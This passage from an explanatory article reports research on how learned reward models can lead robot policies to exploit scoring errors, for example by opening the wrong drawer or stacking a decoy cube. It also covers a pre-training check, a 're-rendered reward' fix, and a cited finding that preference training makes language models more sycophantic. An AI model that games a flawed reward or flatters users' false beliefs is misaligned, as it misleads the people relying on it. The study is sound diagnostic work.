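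Stronger optimisation can make the problem visible. In a restricted version of the experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training only adjusted how often it started from each of 24 sets of random numbers. In two drawer runs, training concentrated on the highest-scoring sets, in which the robot mostly opened the wrong drawer. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 107 of 128 attempts, up from 22, and its successes fell from 22 to 8. The falling success rate would have warned the engineer, but the lighter training in the main experiment gave no such warning.

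The rule isn't specific to robots. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to explain why language models can become more likely to agree with a user's false belief after training on human preferences. They prove that the share of any unwanted behaviour changes by

$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z},$$

where $p$ is its starting share, $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights of attempts with and without the behaviour, and $Z$ is the average weight of all attempts. For the wrong drawers in the table, this is $0.141 \times 0.859 \times (3.39 - 1.87)/2.08$, or about 9 points. The factor $p(1-p)$ means that behaviour the initial policy hardly ever shows can grow only slowly at first, even if the reward model scores it too highly.

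### Predicting which cube the robot would stack

Luo and colleagues found their explanation after training, so it could have been fitted to the results. They therefore tested it on a second task, and this time made their predictions before training. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block. A second cube, either almost the same red or clearly blue, served as a decoy.

The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position and not by its colour. Stacking the decoy therefore took the place of stacking the target, and the relevant comparison was between the scores of these two outcomes. With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from the second position, whichever cube the robot used. This led to three predictions:

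| Arrangement | Average score, target stacked | Average score, decoy stacked | Prediction for wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy second | 0.55 | 0.67 | Rise | 20% → 69% |
| Near-red decoy first, target second | 0.73 | 0.52 | No rise | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy second | 0.67 | about 0.45 | No rise | 18% → 0% |

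All three predictions were correct. Training with Robometer also raised success to 88% and 84% in the second and third arrangements, respectively. The first two arrangements differ only in which cube is where, so the same reward model can improve a policy or ruin it depending on the scene. The third arrangement is the first with blue decoys mixed in. Robometer gave low scores for stacking the blue cube, and because the policy chose the same position with either decoy, those low scores also stopped it from stacking the near-red one.

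The predictions depended on comparing wrong stacks with the right alternative. In the second arrangement, stacking the decoy scored 0.52 and the average over all attempts was 0.34, so the comparison used for the drawers would have wrongly predicted a rise. It would also have failed in the third arrangement, where the overall average was 0.30. Applying the rule to a new task requires knowing which behaviours the policy trades against each other, and that may not be obvious in advance.

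### A check before training

The same reasoning gives a check that needs only attempts by the untrained policy. The engineer collects one batch of attempts, labels each as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and scores them all with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they compete with, training will probably make them more common. The check took 120 to 512 attempts in the experiments, compared with 5,040 for a single training run.

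The check was right in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues trained the full policy, and they made seven of the nine predictions beforehand. For example, it flagged RoboReward 8B because attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.79 for all attempts. The check also works on real video. In the real arm's 120 trials before practice, Robometer gave attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all attempts.

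Nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because four of the studies shared one starting policy and the other five reused a few scenes. The restricted experiments add broader evidence, since they covered both tasks, two reward models and two training algorithms. Across 26 combinations, the rank correlation between the predicted and measured changes in wrong-object failures was 0.89.

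The check can only find kinds of failure that somebody has defined. A simulator can supply the labels if it records where each object is, but with a real robot, a person has to watch the videos. A person watching 120 videos might also notice an unexpected kind of failure that a program looking only for wrong drawers would miss.

### Putting the other drawer back

If the check flags a reward, stopping training early does not solve the problem. With the second starting policy, the rate of opening the wrong drawer had risen by 0.7 points after a quarter of the training, 2.0 after half, 2.7 after three quarters and 3.8 at the end. Over the same period, the success rate rose from 1.1 to 8.4 points above its starting level, so stopping early would have meant fewer wrong drawers but also fewer successes.

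Luo and colleagues tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made the results worse, because a success then scored higher than a wrong drawer only 19% of the time. A small classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels raised success by 15.8 points without making the robot open the wrong drawer more often. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score didn't help further. But training the classifier requires hundreds of labelled attempts, and an engineer who has one that good may not need Robometer.

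The main repair, the *re-rendered reward*, needs no outcome labels. After each attempt, the program edits the saved simulator states, returning every object the instruction does not name to its starting position. It leaves the robot and the named object where they were, redraws the images and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its starting position, so Robometer no longer rewards moving it.

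In the drawer task, the re-rendered reward gave attempts that opened the wrong drawer an average score of 0.19, down from 0.61 and below the new overall average of 0.27. Successful attempts still scored 0.61. Training on this reward raised the success rate by 14.1 points and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by only 1.9, similar to the results of training on the simulator's own signal. In the stacking arrangement where wrong stacks had earlier risen to 69%, training on the re-rendered reward reduced them from 20% to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, policies trained in simulation with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

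Two further experiments support the explanation. When the program drew the images again without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased on both tasks, so the improvement did not come from the second drawing. A cruder rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm. With this rule, successes in the drawer task fell from 88 to 25 of 512 attempts, because nearly every successful attempt also nudges another drawer.

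The re-rendered reward does not account for what happens to unnamed objects, so a robot that opens both drawers can score as highly as one that opens only the middle drawer. The reward also requires a simulator that can restore a saved state, which a robot practising in a real kitchen does not have. Editing real video, as Chang and colleagues did to remove hands, might be a substitute, but Luo and colleagues did not test this.

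The experiments cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs per reward, and the real arm attempted only the drawer task. In both tasks, a similar object was close to the correct one, and the wrong drawer was already partly open. The experiments show that the problem can be severe, but not how common it is in ordinary robot training.

### What accuracy on recordings can predict

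These results may be compatible with the correlation of 0.83 that Lee and colleagues found between a reward model's accuracy and the success of policies trained on it. Their experiment measured only success, which also rose in the drawer task. By that measure alone, Robometer and RoboReward 8B would have counted as useful rewards there.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical reason not to rely on accuracy alone. It shows that low error on the training data does not guarantee low regret after optimisation, where regret is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Average error measures only the size of a reward model's mistakes, and their effect depends on which behaviour they favour.

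The drawer task can illustrate this with two invented reward models. Suppose that a perfect reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and that both models score successes correctly. Model A gives wrong drawers 0.7 and other failures 0. Model B gives wrong drawers 0 and other failures 0.144. With the starting shares from the experiment, both have an average error of about 0.1. The reweighting rule with $\beta = 0.5$ then gives:

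| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Trained on model A | 50% | 23% | 27% |
| Trained on model B | 55% | 6% | 39% |

Success rises by a similar amount with both models, but wrong drawers become more common with A and less common with B.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every attempt correctly can still make learning arbitrarily slow, while a much less accurate one works faster. This is because learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and accuracy measures only the order. If every success scored 0.501 and every failure 0.500, the ranking would be perfect, but with $\beta = 0.5$ the share of successes would rise only from 17.20% to 17.23%.

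Experiments with language models suggest that a reward model's accuracy only partly predicts how well it will work in training. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different numbers of reversed labels. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and tested how well the others could stand in for it. The rank correlation between a model's accuracy and the result of reinforcement learning was 0.61, but models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. The correlation rose to 0.75 when they used the reward only to pick the best of several answers from the policy, without teaching it new behaviour.

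For robots, the 0.83 figure does not show which failures will become more common as successes do. RoboReward 8B had the lowest error in Lee and colleagues' own test, but in the drawer task, training with it increased wrong-drawer openings by about twice as much as successes.
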